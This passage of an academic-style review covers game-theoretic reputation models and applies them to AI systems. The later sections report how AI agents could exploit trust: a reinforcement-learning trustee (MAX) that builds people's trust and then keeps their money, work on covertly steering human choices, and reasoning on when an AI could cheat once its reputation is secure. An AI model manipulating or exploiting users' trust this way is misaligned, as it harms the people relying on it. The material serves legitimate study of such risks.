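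Kreps and Wilson wrote that the analysis comes down to choosing which doubts to assume, and that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this." If rivals suspected the chain of always sharing, for example, they would behave just as they did in Selten's game. Wolitzky describes a later theorem by Fudenberg and Maskin which shows that, in a long game with a fixed end, by choosing which types are suspected, an analyst can support almost any outcome that both players prefer to the one-shot equilibrium.

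### A floor under the agent's payoff

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a result that depends much less on the choice of types. They work out the lowest payoff a patient player can get in any equilibrium, rather than what the players will do.

Mailath illustrates it with a firm that meets a new customer in every period. The firm chooses high or low effort. At the same time, the customer either buys the firm's expensive product or declines it and takes a cheap one. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff and the second is the customer's:

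| | Buy | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always gets 1 more from low effort than from high effort. If the firm and customer play only once, the firm chooses low effort, the customer declines, and each gets 1. If the firm could commit to high effort in advance, the customer would buy and the firm would get 2. A customer who believes the firm will choose high effort with probability $\pi$ expects $3\pi$ from buying and $1+\pi$ from declining, so the customer buys if $\pi$ is at least 1/2.

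Now let the game go on for ever. Customers see everything the firm has done, and at the start they give probability 0.01 to a committed type that always works hard. Suppose an ordinary firm decides to copy that type in every period. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that customers give to the committed type at the start of period $t$, and $\pi_t$ the probability they give to high effort in that period, from either type. The committed type works hard for certain, so once customers have seen high effort, Bayes' rule gives

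$$\mu_{t+1}=\frac{\mu_t}{\pi_t}.$$

A customer declines only if $\pi_t$ is 1/2 or less, so $\mu$ at least doubles each time a customer declines and the firm works hard anyway. As long as the firm keeps working hard, $\mu$ never falls, because each update divides it by a probability. If $\mu$ starts at 0.01, six doublings raise it to at least 0.64. From then on, customers assign at least that probability to high effort, so they buy.

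The firm can thus meet at most six doubting customers, however the equilibrium arranges them. The worst case is that all six come first. The firm then earns 0 for six periods and 2 for ever after. With a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.99, and with payoffs expressed as an average per period, this is worth

$$0.99^6\times 2\approx 1.88,$$

or about 94 per cent of the payoff from binding itself in advance. The firm may have a better plan than copying the committed type. But in equilibrium it can't earn less than copying would give it, or it would switch.

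Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, proves the general version. Let $q$ be a probability such that opponents respond to the committed action as if they were certain of it whenever they give it more than $q$. Then there are at most $K=\ln\mu_0/\ln q$ periods of doubt, where $\mu_0$ is the starting reputation, and the agent earns at least

$$\delta^{K}u^{*}+(1-\delta^{K})\,u_{\min}.$$

Here $u^{*}$ is the payoff from binding itself in advance and $u_{\min}$ is the worst it can get in a single period while copying. For the firm, rounding $K$ down to a whole number gives these floors:

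| Starting reputation | Most doubting customers | $\delta=0.9$ | $\delta=0.99$ | $\delta=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

Cutting the starting reputation from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only 13 doubting customers. A patient firm can easily absorb the loss from them, but an impatient firm can't. A payoff floor of 0.27 is useless to the impatient firm, because it can always get at least 1 by never working hard.

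### Payoffs without good conduct

The bound protects the firm but does much less for its customers, because the firm's ideal reputation is for working hard only some of the time. Mailath points out that a firm known to work hard at random, slightly more than half the time, would still sell to everyone and would earn an average payoff of nearly 2.5. If customers think the firm might be of this type, a patient firm can secure almost that much. Its customers would average about 1.5 each, half of what they get from a firm that always works hard.

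Even if the only committed type always works hard, an ordinary firm need not do the same. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2020) work out the smallest share of the time that a patient player can take the committed action in equilibrium. With the payoffs above, that share is one third. For two thirds of the time, the firm works hard with probability one half, customers buy, and the firm averages 2.5. For the rest, it slacks, customers decline, and it gets 1. Its overall average is 2, the same as it would earn by always working hard. Customers average about 1.33, only a little more than the 1 they would get if reputation didn't exist.

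More demanding customers do better. If they bought only when high effort had a probability of at least 0.8, then by the same formula the firm would have to work hard at least two thirds of the time. Li and Pei suggest that a government could achieve this by subsidising the cheap product, which gives customers a better alternative. Unlike the client in the two-state model, these customers detect everything, so the outcome depends on how much good conduct they insist on before they buy.

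### What the proof assumes

The agent must be patient, as the table shows. Customers must also see its past actions, and a noisy record makes the proof harder.

Customers must give the committed type that always works hard some positive probability from the start. If $\mu$ is 0, dividing it by $\pi$ leaves it at 0, and no amount of hard work will convince them that the firm is committed. They can also suspect that the firm works hard only in even-numbered periods, or only until some date. The doubling argument still holds because it assumes nothing about the other types.

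The assumption that each customer cares only about the present purchase fits long relationships worst. Manea notes that a single very impatient customer could replace the series of new ones. But a person who expects to deal with the same agent for years has to consider how the agent will react to being trusted. Wolitzky gives the example of a partner who suspects that the agent will behave well only until the partner starts to cooperate, and will then turn on them. Good behaviour before then can't refute this suspicion, because an agent with that plan would behave well too. The partner could find out only by cooperating, which the suspicion gives them a reason to avoid.

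The result can still hold when the opponent is long-lived. In the chain-store game, Kreps and Wilson find the same equilibrium whether the chain faces many rivals once each or one rival many times. The equilibrium changes if the chain is also unsure whether the rival is a type that enters whatever happens. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and the game becomes a war of attrition in which each keeps fighting at a loss, hoping the other will give in first.

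### Imitation is not goodwill

In the Beta model from robotics, how much a success raises trust depends on the person's totals of good and bad experiences. In the reputation model, it depends on how likely the person thought the success was. Hard work doubles $\mu$ if customers thought it had a 50% chance of happening, and leaves $\mu$ unchanged if they were sure of it. Biswas and colleagues' participants behaved a little like this, changing their reports mostly after surprising outcomes.

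The effect of a failure also differs. In the Beta model, one failure lowers trust by a few points. But if the committed type always works hard, one lapse reduces the firm's reputation to zero, and no later effort restores it. Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputation easy to destroy, and they suggest that this fragility partly explains its power, much as an unforgiving client kept the adviser honest in the two-state model.

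The bigger difference is that a good record may not make customers any more confident that the firm is the committed type. In one equilibrium of the product-choice game, the ordinary firm works hard in every period because customers would stop buying after any lapse. Both types then behave identically, so $\pi$ is always 1, and after a thousand flawless periods customers still give the committed type a probability of 0.01. They are right to buy, since they can count on high effort tomorrow, but would be wrong to conclude that the firm cares about them or would keep working hard if it were about to close. A robot's trust model with a fixed rule would by then show nearly complete trust, without distinguishing confidence in what the agent will do next from confidence in what it would do with nothing at stake.

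These customers reason like Losey and Sadigh's rational person, who asked which robots would gain from carrying one plate. In equilibrium, an agent can't lure them into purchases that lose them money on average, because they judge the odds of good conduct correctly and buy only when those odds justify it. They may still gain very little, as in Li and Pei's worst case.

### When doubt hides the evidence

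The argument fails in the trust game, where the players move in turn. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modifying when moves aren't simultaneous, because different strategies of the long-lived player can then look the same to observers.

In the product-choice game, a customer who declined the expensive product still took the cheap one, and later customers could see how hard the firm had worked. The firm could therefore respond to customers' doubts by working hard. A trustee has no such opportunity when an investor sends nothing, because the record is the same whether the trustee would have returned the money or kept it.

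Suppose the trust game from the first section has a new investor in each round, who sends either all \$10 or nothing. With the amounts used there, the investor gains \$10 if the trustee is honest and loses \$10 if not, so the investor sends the money only if the probability of honesty is at least 1/2, the same threshold as the customer's. Suppose also that investors give probability 0.01 to the trustee being committed to honesty, and expect an ordinary trustee to keep everything. The first investor then sends nothing. The second has therefore learned nothing about the trustee and also sends nothing, as does every later investor for the same reason.

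No investor has a reason to deviate, and the trustee never gets to act, so this is an equilibrium. The trustee earns \$10 a round instead of the \$20 that honesty would have earned, and neither patience nor a much better starting reputation helps. Investors who thought the trustee 40 per cent likely to be committed would still hold back for ever, whereas one per cent was nearly enough to guarantee the firm its full payoff. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) confirms that in games of this kind the patient player may earn no more than it would without any trust, even if there is a small chance that it is a commitment type.

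The chain-store game also has players moving in turn, yet reputation works there because the chain wants rivals to stay away. A rival that doubts the chain's toughness enters, which gives the chain a chance to prove it, but an investor who doubts the trustee's honesty stays away, so the trustee can't demonstrate it. Reputations for toughness are therefore easier to establish than reputations for honesty, at least when people can avoid the agent altogether.

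Chen and colleagues' robot had the same difficulty with the wine glass, and it got around this with the plastic bottles because failing with them carried no penalty. Small stakes alone are not enough, since an investor who could gain or lose only \$1 would still want even odds. A new agent in a trust game needs either a task in which failure costs the investor nothing or an investor willing to take a bad bet.

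### Sellers who are all tempted

A seller who feels no temptation is hard to believe in, although commitment types are convenient for proofs. *Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021), the published version of the paper, does without them. A long-lived seller meets a new buyer in each period. If the buyer doesn't trust the seller, both get 0. If the buyer does, the seller gets 1 from low effort and $1-k$ from high effort, where the cost $k$ is between 0 and 1. Every seller is therefore tempted to betray a buyer who has just trusted them. Sellers differ only in $k$, which buyers don't know.

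Suppose the seller's cost of high effort, $k$, is either 0.2 or 0.6, and a buyer gains as much from high effort as they lose from low effort, so they trust the seller only if high effort is at least as likely as low effort. If buyers knew $k$, the seller could earn at most $1-k$ per period, which is 0.8 or 0.4. This is because buyers trust the seller only when there is some chance of high effort. Always choosing high effort when trusted is therefore one of the seller's best plans, and it never earns more than $1-k$ per period.

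When buyers don't know the cost, a patient seller of type $j$ can earn up to

$$v_j=(1-p^{*}k_j)\times\frac{1-k_1}{1-p^{*}k_1},$$

where $p^{*}$ is the probability of high effort that buyers require, here 1/2, and $k_1$ is the lowest possible cost. The first factor is what the seller would earn by working hard just often enough to keep buyers willing. The second is the share of periods in which buyers trust, and it is below 1 because even the low-cost seller needs an incentive to work. The low-cost seller still gets 0.8, since there is nobody better to imitate. The high-cost seller gets $0.7\times 0.89$, or about 0.62, instead of 0.4. The extra 0.22 comes entirely from buyers' uncertainty about which seller they face.

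Pei constructs equilibria that come close to these payoffs. At first, buyers trust the seller and slowly learn about the seller's cost. Both types sometimes slack, but the low-cost seller works hard more often, so high effort raises the seller's reputation and low effort lowers it. When a high-cost seller's reputation is nearly perfect, the seller slacks for certain and collects the full gain from betrayal. Because low-cost sellers also slack sometimes, a lapse is only weak evidence of a high cost, and the seller can rebuild the reputation, which the chain store could never do after sharing once.

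The learning phase can't last forever. A seller who slacks too often ends it early and earns less afterwards. It also ends if the seller's reputation becomes perfect. Once it ends, buyers learn nothing more, and in each period either they trust the seller and the seller works hard, or they don't trust the seller. The learning phase lasts longer if the seller is more patient or if buyers are more willing to trust.

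During the learning phase of Pei's equilibria, the seller's reputation depends only on how many times they have worked hard and how many times they have slacked. Guo and Yang's Beta model also predicts trust from two running totals, but there the totals describe how people happen to react. In Pei's equilibria, rational buyers can rely on the totals because of how both types of seller behave, and the sellers choose when to slack knowing how buyers will count it.

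Like the trust game, Pei's model has equilibria in which no buyer ever trusts the seller. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, a patient high-cost seller works hard no more often than they slack, as Pei's earlier version shows for the numbers used here. Buyers who trust such a seller therefore gain nothing on average and may lose. Each of them was still right to trust the seller, because at the time of the purchase the chance of high effort, taking both types of seller into account, was at least one half.

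## Why reputations fade or fail to form

In the product-choice game, each customer saw exactly how hard the firm had worked in the past. Most customers see less than that. Diners, for example, can judge a meal but can't see the effort behind it, and even a careful cook sometimes burns the fish. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, and it changes how long a reputation can last.

### Noisy signals

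Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, add noise to the same game. Customers no longer see the firm's effort, only a signal of it, such as a review. Suppose a review is good with probability $p=0.9$ after high effort and $q=0.3$ after low effort. If customers know that the firm is an ordinary, self-interested one, even a very patient firm can average at most

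$$2-\frac{1-p}{p-q}\approx 1.83$$

per period. It can't reach 2, the payoff from binding itself to high effort, because customers must sometimes punish it for bad reviews to keep it working, and some of those reviews are bad luck.

If customers give even a small probability to a type committed to high effort, a patient firm again earns nearly 2 in every equilibrium, so the payoff bound holds despite the noise. But Cripps and colleagues prove that if the firm is in fact ordinary, its reputation eventually disappears, meaning that the probability customers give to the committed type falls to zero.

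The proof rules out every other outcome. A belief revised by Bayes' rule must eventually settle, and it won't settle on certainty about something false. If it settles between 0 and 1, customers must have stopped learning about the firm's type from reviews. That is possible only if they expect an ordinary firm to work as hard as a committed one. Customers who expect that will buy regardless of the latest review. But then an ordinary firm can slack, earn 3 instead of 2, and lose almost nothing by it. It would therefore slack, which contradicts what customers expect.

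Customers are slow to detect a firm that slacks only occasionally. Suppose an ordinary firm slacks 5 per cent of the time and customers expect this of ordinary firms. Its reviews are good 87 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for a committed firm. If customers think the two types equally likely, one bad review lowers the probability of commitment only from 0.50 to 0.43, and a good one raises it to 0.51. But over 1,000 reviews of an ordinary firm, the odds that it is committed typically fall by a factor of about 100.

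When customers see effort perfectly, a reputation for always working hard can last forever, because a single lapse would expose the firm. But if the committed type works hard only some of the time, a lapse doesn't show that the firm is not that type, and the reputation fades even though customers see effort perfectly. This applies to the most profitable reputation in the previous section, which was for working hard slightly more than half the time.

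### Why the payoff bound still holds

The two results are compatible. The payoff bound is for a given starting reputation, and it limits how little a sufficiently patient firm will earn on average, counting from the start. Cripps and colleagues hold the firm's patience fixed and describe what customers believe after a very long time. At a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 periods makes up 0.004 per cent of the firm's discounted total, so the firm can earn nearly 2 on average and still end up with no reputation.

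The table of payoff floors in the previous section showed that the bound also weakens as the reputation falls. Once the reputation is low enough, the firm would need to be more patient for the bound to help it.

When a reputation fades, late customers are worse off. Under a technical assumption, Cripps and colleagues construct equilibria in which an ordinary firm almost certainly eventually slacks in every period while customers buy the cheap product. They remark that customers may therefore care about their place in the queue. They also argue that the long run is often the right thing to study, because an analyst may not know how old a relationship is.

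### Firms that may have changed hands

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to renew customers' doubts. Mailath and Samuelson do this in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* by having firms occasionally leave the market and new owners take over their reputations. Competent firms can choose how hard to work, while inept firms always make little effort. A competent firm works hard to show that it isn't inept, whereas the firm in the previous section worked hard to pass for a committed type.

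In *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) presents a version in which customers pay what they expect the product to be worth, and each period the firm's type is redrawn with probability $\lambda$ without customers noticing. If $\lambda$ is 0, a competent firm that never randomises never works. After a long run of good reviews, customers would be so sure of its competence that one bad review would hardly matter, so the firm would slack. A competent firm that slacks is no better than an inept one, so customers would stop paying for the reputation, and the firm would have no reason to build it.

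Replacement prevents this. Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda$ is 0.05, half of the replacements are competent, and reviews are as informative as before. Customers who expect competent firms to work hard will never be more than about 96 per cent sure that a firm is competent, however good its record, because it may have just changed hands. One bad review then cuts their confidence to about 77 per cent and reduces the price they will pay by about 13 per cent. Without replacement, customers who were 99.99 per cent sure would still be 99.93 per cent sure after a bad review.

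If effort costs the firm little enough, a competent firm always works hard in one equilibrium. In another it never does, because when customers expect no effort, the price doesn't depend on the firm's record. If $\lambda$ is 1, every period brings a new draw, so past reviews carry no information about the present firm, and it never works hard. Lasting effort requires some turnover, but not so much that the record becomes uninformative.

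Firms can also buy and sell names. Wolitzky reports that in Mailath and Samuelson's model, competent newcomers tend to buy middling reputations and build them up, while inept ones buy either poor reputations or excellent ones, which they then run down. In *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013), firms can abandon a name. A firm whose reputation falls below a new entrant's leaves the market, so entrants have the lowest reputation of any active firm. Some firms that leave return under a new name, so a bad record can do little more harm than reduce a firm's reputation to a newcomer's.

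### Building a reputation and spending it

Customers' doubts also return if customers can't see far into the past. *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2009) studies a long-lived player whose partners see only its actions in the last $K$ periods. Any such player can restore a clean record by behaving well for $K$ periods, and an ordinary player may do this repeatedly.

The following invented example has $K=3$. A firm earns 1 per unit sold if it works hard and 2 if it slacks. Each customer buys up to one unit, in an amount equal to the probability of high effort. The discount factor is 0.9, 28 per cent of firms are committed to high effort, and customers don't know how old a firm is. In one equilibrium, an ordinary firm behaves like this:

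| Most recent slacking on the record | Chance that an ordinary firm works hard | Units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Last period | 39% | 0.39 |
| Two periods ago | 61% | 0.61 |
| Three periods ago | 73% | 0.73 |
| None | 0% | 0.80 |

A customer who sees a lapse knows that the firm is ordinary, but still buys because the firm has a reason to rebuild its record. Sales rise as the lapse gets older, by just enough to make rebuilding as profitable as slacking again immediately. Once the record is clean, the firm slacks and the cycle starts over. Customers who see a clean record buy 0.80 units because 80 per cent of firms with clean records are committed, but these customers are the most exposed, since the other 20 per cent of firms are about to slack.

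An ordinary firm in this example slacks in about 55 per cent of periods. Greater patience doesn't end the cycle, since the firm still slacks on a clean record at a discount factor of 0.99. A short record weakens the deterrent much as quick forgiveness did in the two-state model.

Liu and Skrzypacz also show that when records are limited, the agent is guaranteed a minimum payoff at any moment in the relationship, whereas the earlier bound for full records applies only at the beginning.

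The kind of news that reaches customers can also affect whether cycles occur. Wolitzky describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's quality depends on its past investment. If customers learn only from breakthroughs that prove high quality, the firm invests when its reputation is low and stops when it is high, so its reputation repeatedly rises and falls. If they learn only from breakdowns that prove low quality, a firm with a good reputation keeps investing to protect it, but a firm with a poor reputation lets its quality slip and may never invest again after a breakdown.

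### The mechanic who fears looking dishonest

In the models discussed so far, concern for reputation makes agents behave better, at least for a time. Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a case in *Bad Reputation* where it destroys all the value of the relationship.

A mechanic meets a new motorist in each period. Every car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist's payoff is $u$ from the right repair and $-w$ from the wrong one, where $w > u$. A motorist who stays away gets 0. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, so has no incentive to cheat. A bad mechanic replaces every engine. Motorists see which repairs the mechanic has made before, but not which ones the cars needed.

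If everyone knew that the mechanic was good, he would always make the right repair and every motorist would come. Now suppose motorists think there is a 1 per cent chance that he is bad, and let $u=1$ and $w=2$. A bad mechanic gives the motorist $-0.5$ on average, so even if good mechanics are honest, motorists stay away once the chance that he is bad exceeds two thirds. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. The chance that he is bad is 56 per cent after seven replacements in a row and 72 per cent after eight, at which point motorists stay away.

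Consider a good mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row and now finds that the eighth car really needs one too. Replacing it earns 1 today and nothing afterwards, because motorists stop coming. A tune-up is the wrong repair and costs 2, but a bad mechanic never does tune-ups, so it proves that this one is good. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, the tune-up is better whenever the discount factor is above

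$$\frac{u+w}{2u+w}=0.75.$$

A patient mechanic therefore does a tune-up whatever the eighth car needs. The eighth motorist foresees this and stays away, because a good mechanic would now be right only half the time, the same as a bad one. But then seven engine replacements in a row are enough to end the business, so the mechanic faces the same problem after six. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, who also stays away.

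This happens even though the mechanic wants to help, 99 per cent of mechanics are good, and an honest one would have only a 1 in 256 chance of starting with eight engine replacements. In other equilibria, motorists sometimes avoid a mechanic they know to be good, but the good mechanic's average payoff still shrinks towards zero as patience increases.

In *When is Reputation Bad?* (2008), Ely, Fudenberg and Levine work out when this can happen. Customers must be able to stay away, which hides what the agent would have done. Every action that attracts customers must risk producing a signal that looks bad, and the agent must have another action that makes the signal less likely but is not what customers want. Ely and colleagues suggest that doctors and stockbrokers may face the same problem.

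Ely and colleagues show that the problem remains even if motorists also learn whether earlier repairs worked, as long as those reports contain some error. Limiting motorists to the most recent $T$ periods doesn't necessarily solve it either. In *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, when $T$ is large, a patient mechanic and the motorists behave as they do with a full record.

Motorists return if they think a mechanic is likely enough to be committed to honesty, but a small chance is not sufficient. When committed honest mechanics and committed bad ones are both rare, the honest ones must be vastly more common than the bad ones to make a difference. An ordinary good mechanic who has just replaced seven engines still wants to do a tune-up to show that they aren't bad.

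Ely and Välimäki also find that the loss can be avoided when every party has long-run objectives. A motorist who will come back has more reason than a one-time visitor to take a chance on a suspect mechanic, because learning that the mechanic is good will be useful next time.

### A standard that nobody can meet

The motorists correctly suspected that some mechanics were bad, but Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, shows that a patient agent can lose the benefit of reputation because of a tiny mistake in what people expect from a committed type.

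The model is the product-choice game with noisy reviews. An ordinary firm gets good reviews with probability $p$ when it works hard and $q$ when it slacks. A committed firm also gets them with probability $p$. Customers are right about the ordinary firm, but they think a committed firm would get good reviews with probability $p+\varepsilon$, perhaps because they imagine that commitment includes exceptional quality control.

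Vong proves that for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, a sufficiently patient ordinary firm can earn essentially no more than it could if customers knew it was ordinary. With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.3$, the firm loses its guarantee of nearly 2 and can earn at most 1.83. If reviews are less informative, say $p=0.6$ and $q=0.4$, the most it can earn is 1, which it could get by never working hard.

Under the general theorem, the benefit of reputation collapses if no behaviour by the agent, including random behaviour, could produce the mix of signals that people expect from the committed type. Whatever the agent does, its record eventually fits an ordinary agent better than a committed one. Suppose customers expect 91 per cent good reviews from a committed firm, and 90 per cent from an ordinary one because they expect it to work hard. If the firm does work hard, the odds they give to its being committed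 halve about every 1,200 reviews.

Reputation survives in a slightly altered form if some behaviour could produce the mix of reviews customers expect. For example, a committed type might work hard 60 per cent of the time and get 66 per cent good reviews, while customers expect 67 per cent. An ordinary firm can reach 67 per cent by working hard about 62 per cent of the time, and can build a reputation for doing so. But the benefit collapses again if some reviews are inconclusive, at a rate that doesn't depend on effort, and customers believe a committed firm would get slightly fewer of them than it actually would. No amount of work can then produce the record they expect.

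The result is about extremely patient agents. If a reputation takes 1,200 periods to halve, a firm with a discount factor of 0.99 puts almost no weight on what happens after that. A smaller mistake matters only to a more patient firm.

### Promises that may prove impossible to keep

An agent may also look dishonest because it couldn't keep a promise. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, give the example of Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers. Losses at recently acquired foreign businesses unexpectedly wiped out the surplus, making it hard to pay high bonuses.

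In one model, a firm learns its costs and gets some information about which actions will be possible, then announces what it intends to do. An honest type keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunistic type announces and does whatever pays best. Each customer sees the current promise and whether the firm kept its earlier ones, but not whether a broken promise was impossible to keep.

A reputation for keeping promises can be worth more than one for always doing the same thing. In one example, supplying high quality earns a firm 1 when costs are low but loses it 1 when costs are high, even if customers buy. A firm that always supplies high quality averages 0, while one that promises high quality only when costs are low, and admits to low quality when they are high, averages 0.5 because customers stay away then and the firm loses nothing.

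Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm of either type can secure nearly this kind of payoff in every equilibrium if two conditions hold. The firm must usually know what it will be able to do when it makes a promise, and every action must sometimes be the only one available. If every action is always possible, there are equilibria in which neither type earns anything.

Occasional constraints help because they sometimes force even an honest firm to make each of the possible promises. Customers will doubt a promise only if they think an opportunistic firm would often break it, so if the firm keeps it, they have reason to raise their estimate of the firm's honesty. But bad luck can still hurt the firm's reputation, and some customers may doubt the firm however long it has been in business. Those periods of doubt are a small share of the discounted total only if the firm is good at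 predicting what it can do.

The result can fail if customers see every past promise and action. An opportunistic firm then can't establish a reputation for honesty just by keeping its word. It must also make the promises an honest firm would have made, which may not be the ones that suit it best. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which the firm therefore earns less than its commitment payoff.

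### AI systems that are updated, copied and shared

These models describe firms and mechanics, so applying them to AI systems requires interpretation. Replacement seems to fit an AI system whose developer updates it without telling users, because users can never be sure they still have the system they trusted last month. That uncertainty could give the developer a lasting reason to maintain quality, as long as updates aren't so frequent or drastic that past experience becomes irrelevant. If each version has its own name, users may start a new record with every release, and the developer may be able to leave a bad record behind, as Vial and Zurita's firms do.

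Copying and mass use affect how fast evidence accumulates. If a system misbehaves 5 per cent of the time and reviews are as noisy as in the earlier example, it would take about 1,000 reviews to reduce the odds of commitment a hundredfold. One person who forms one impression a day would take nearly three years to collect that many, while a thousand people who share their impressions would take a day, as long as the copies behave alike. People who use a system in private conversations may never share what they learn. Each then has little evidence, and the system can misbehave for longer before any of them notices.

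A copy in one conversation may also not know what its user has read or experienced elsewhere. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002) show in an earlier version of their paper that reputations still fade under this kind of ignorance. An agent that can't observe people's beliefs doesn't know when cheating has become safe, but it eventually becomes confident enough to cheat.

Of the model's assumptions, the one that each customer appears only once fits regular users least well. Someone who works with the same assistant every day can risk testing it, which should make the mechanic's problem less severe. The problem seems more likely among people trying a system for the first time, who can easily leave and can't check its answers. To keep them, an assistant might avoid giving a frank and correct answer about a drug dose because a reckless system would give the same answer.

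Vong's result may apply to people who believe a truly careful AI system would never make a factual error. If every system makes some errors, none can produce the record these people associate with care, so a developer gains less by trying to earn a reputation for care. A similar problem arises when an assistant promises to finish a task and fails, because the user often can't tell whether it was unable to or didn't try. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the agent can overcome this problem by knowing fairly accurately what it can do before it promises.

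## What learning agents do with a trusting partner

In reputation theory, firms and mechanics work out their best strategy from a complete description of the game. A learning agent can do without that description by trying different actions and repeating those that earn the most reward. It can learn to manage a partner's trust this way even if its designers never mention trust.

### An agent trained to keep the money

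Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an agent to play the trustee in a ten-round trust game with people. In each round, the investor gets 20 units and can send any number of them to the agent. The agent receives three times the amount sent and returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of what it receives.

Learning directly from people would have taken far too many games, so Dezfouli and colleagues first built a simulated investor. They recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that chose its repayments at random, and fitted a recurrent neural network to the records. After each round, the network takes in the latest investment and repayment, updates a few numbers that summarise the game so far, and predicts the next investment. Three such numbers worked best. They serve the same purpose as the trust level in Chen and colleagues'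 robot, but nobody decided in advance what they should mean. Because they are fitted to predict how much people will send, they strictly track reliance rather than trust.

The team then froze the network and trained a reinforcement learner to play the trustee against it. The learner could read the three numbers, so the simulated investor's state wasn't hidden and the problem was an MDP. When the trained agent plays with a real person, the network runs alongside and gives the agent an estimate of that person's state based on what the person sends.

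Dezfouli and colleagues trained agents with two different rewards. The MAX agent's reward in each round was the amount it kept. The FAIR agent got no reward until the end of the game, and then a penalty equal to the difference between the two players' total earnings.

MAX played with 209 new people. It started with high repayments and then cut them sharply. If someone sent very little in an early round, it returned up to 75 per cent to encourage them. In the last round it returned nothing, as a selfish trustee would. It earned significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee (p < .001). *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it earned 273 units from people. If investors had sent everything in every round and received half of the tripled amount back, each side would have earned 300. MAX therefore earned nearly as much as it would have under full cooperation,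 while people received much less than an equal share.

FAIR played with 155 people. It repaid more than MAX, and investments rose over the rounds. If the investor sends $I$ units, the two players earn the same in that round when the agent returns the fraction

$$\frac{2}{3}-\frac{10}{3I}$$

of the tripled amount. That is a third if the investor sends 10 units and a half if the investor sends all 20. If the investor sends fewer than 5, the investor stays ahead even if the agent keeps everything. FAIR therefore had its own reason to encourage larger investments. It repaid small early ones generously, which widened the gap for the moment but made it easier to balance the totals later.

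### The same model of people, two different rewards

MAX and FAIR differed only in their rewards. They learned from the same simulated investor and had the same information about each person they met. An agent's ability to predict and influence trust doesn't determine whether it will exploit it. The two agents would have been hard to tell apart at first, because both repaid cautious investors generously.

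FAIR can avoid a penalty even when the investor loses by trusting it, though. If an investor sends 5 units and gets nothing back, both players end the round with 15, so FAIR incurs no penalty, but the investor would have had 20 by sending nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that both people and FAIR earned a lot in the actual games, but the reward didn't guarantee this.

Participants played for small stakes. They earned 40 cents plus one cent per unit, so someone who never sent anything would have made \$2.40. They could send nothing, but they couldn't switch to another trustee. The game lasted only ten rounds, and the agent's policy stayed fixed after training, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat MAX if they met it again. The random trustee was also easy to beat, since it gave back half of the money on average. A simple rule, such as repaying well for three rounds and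 then keeping everything, might have done about as well as MAX, but Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test one.

Another limit is that the network simulating the investor learned from people's responses to random repayments, but then had to predict their responses to a deliberate strategy. The agents performed only slightly worse with people than with the network, so its predictions were fairly good. People may also be more careful if they know they face a machine. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on experiments in which people trusted less when they knew that an AI was making decisions for their partner, but behaved normally when they weren't sure.

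This kind of exploitation depends on an accurate model of the partner. Dezfouli and colleagues showed this with a simpler task, in which people repeatedly chose one of two squares and sometimes won a reward. An agent decided when each square would give a reward, but had to assign both the same number of rewards. It still got people to choose its target square 70 per cent of the time. The same agent got a simulated learner that followed a standard algorithm to choose the target only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for an agent trained on that algorithm.

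People differ in how easily an agent can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied the two-square task with smaller networks that are easier to interpret. They could partly predict people's susceptibility from their ordinary behaviour (r = −0.60), and classed 36 per cent of people as resistant. They suggest fitting such networks to users' activity logs and treating unusual changes in how users respond to rewards as a sign of covert steering. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023) shows that an estimate of a person's trust can also help an attacker choose when to mislead them.

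### How people plan in the same game

The simulated investor predicts what people will do but doesn't explain why. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) models the reasoning of both players in the same ten-round game. Its model is an interactive POMDP, in which the hidden part of each player's state includes a model of the other player.

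Each player in their model cares about money but may also feel guilty about being ahead. If the trustee earns $x_T$ in a round and the investor earns $x_I$, the trustee's payoff is

$$u_T=x_T-\alpha\max(x_T-x_I,\,0),$$

where $\alpha$ measures guilt. While the trustee is ahead, keeping one more unit adds 1 to $x_T$ and widens the gap by 2, so it changes the payoff by $1-2\alpha$. A greedy trustee, with $\alpha=0$, gains a full point. A pragmatic one, with $\alpha=0.4$, gains only 0.2, and a guilty one, with $\alpha=1$, loses a point. Neither player knows the other's guilt. Both start by giving each of the three values equal probability, and they learn from what the other does.

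Players also differ in how deeply they think about each other. A level 0 investor just tries to infer how guilty the trustee is. A level 0 trustee gains nothing by planning ahead, because it assumes that its repayments don't affect later investments. A level 1 trustee realises that the investor is inferring its guilt and that its repayments can influence the investor's belief. A level 2 investor allows for a trustee who thinks this way, much as Losey and Sadigh's rational person allows for a robot that pretends.

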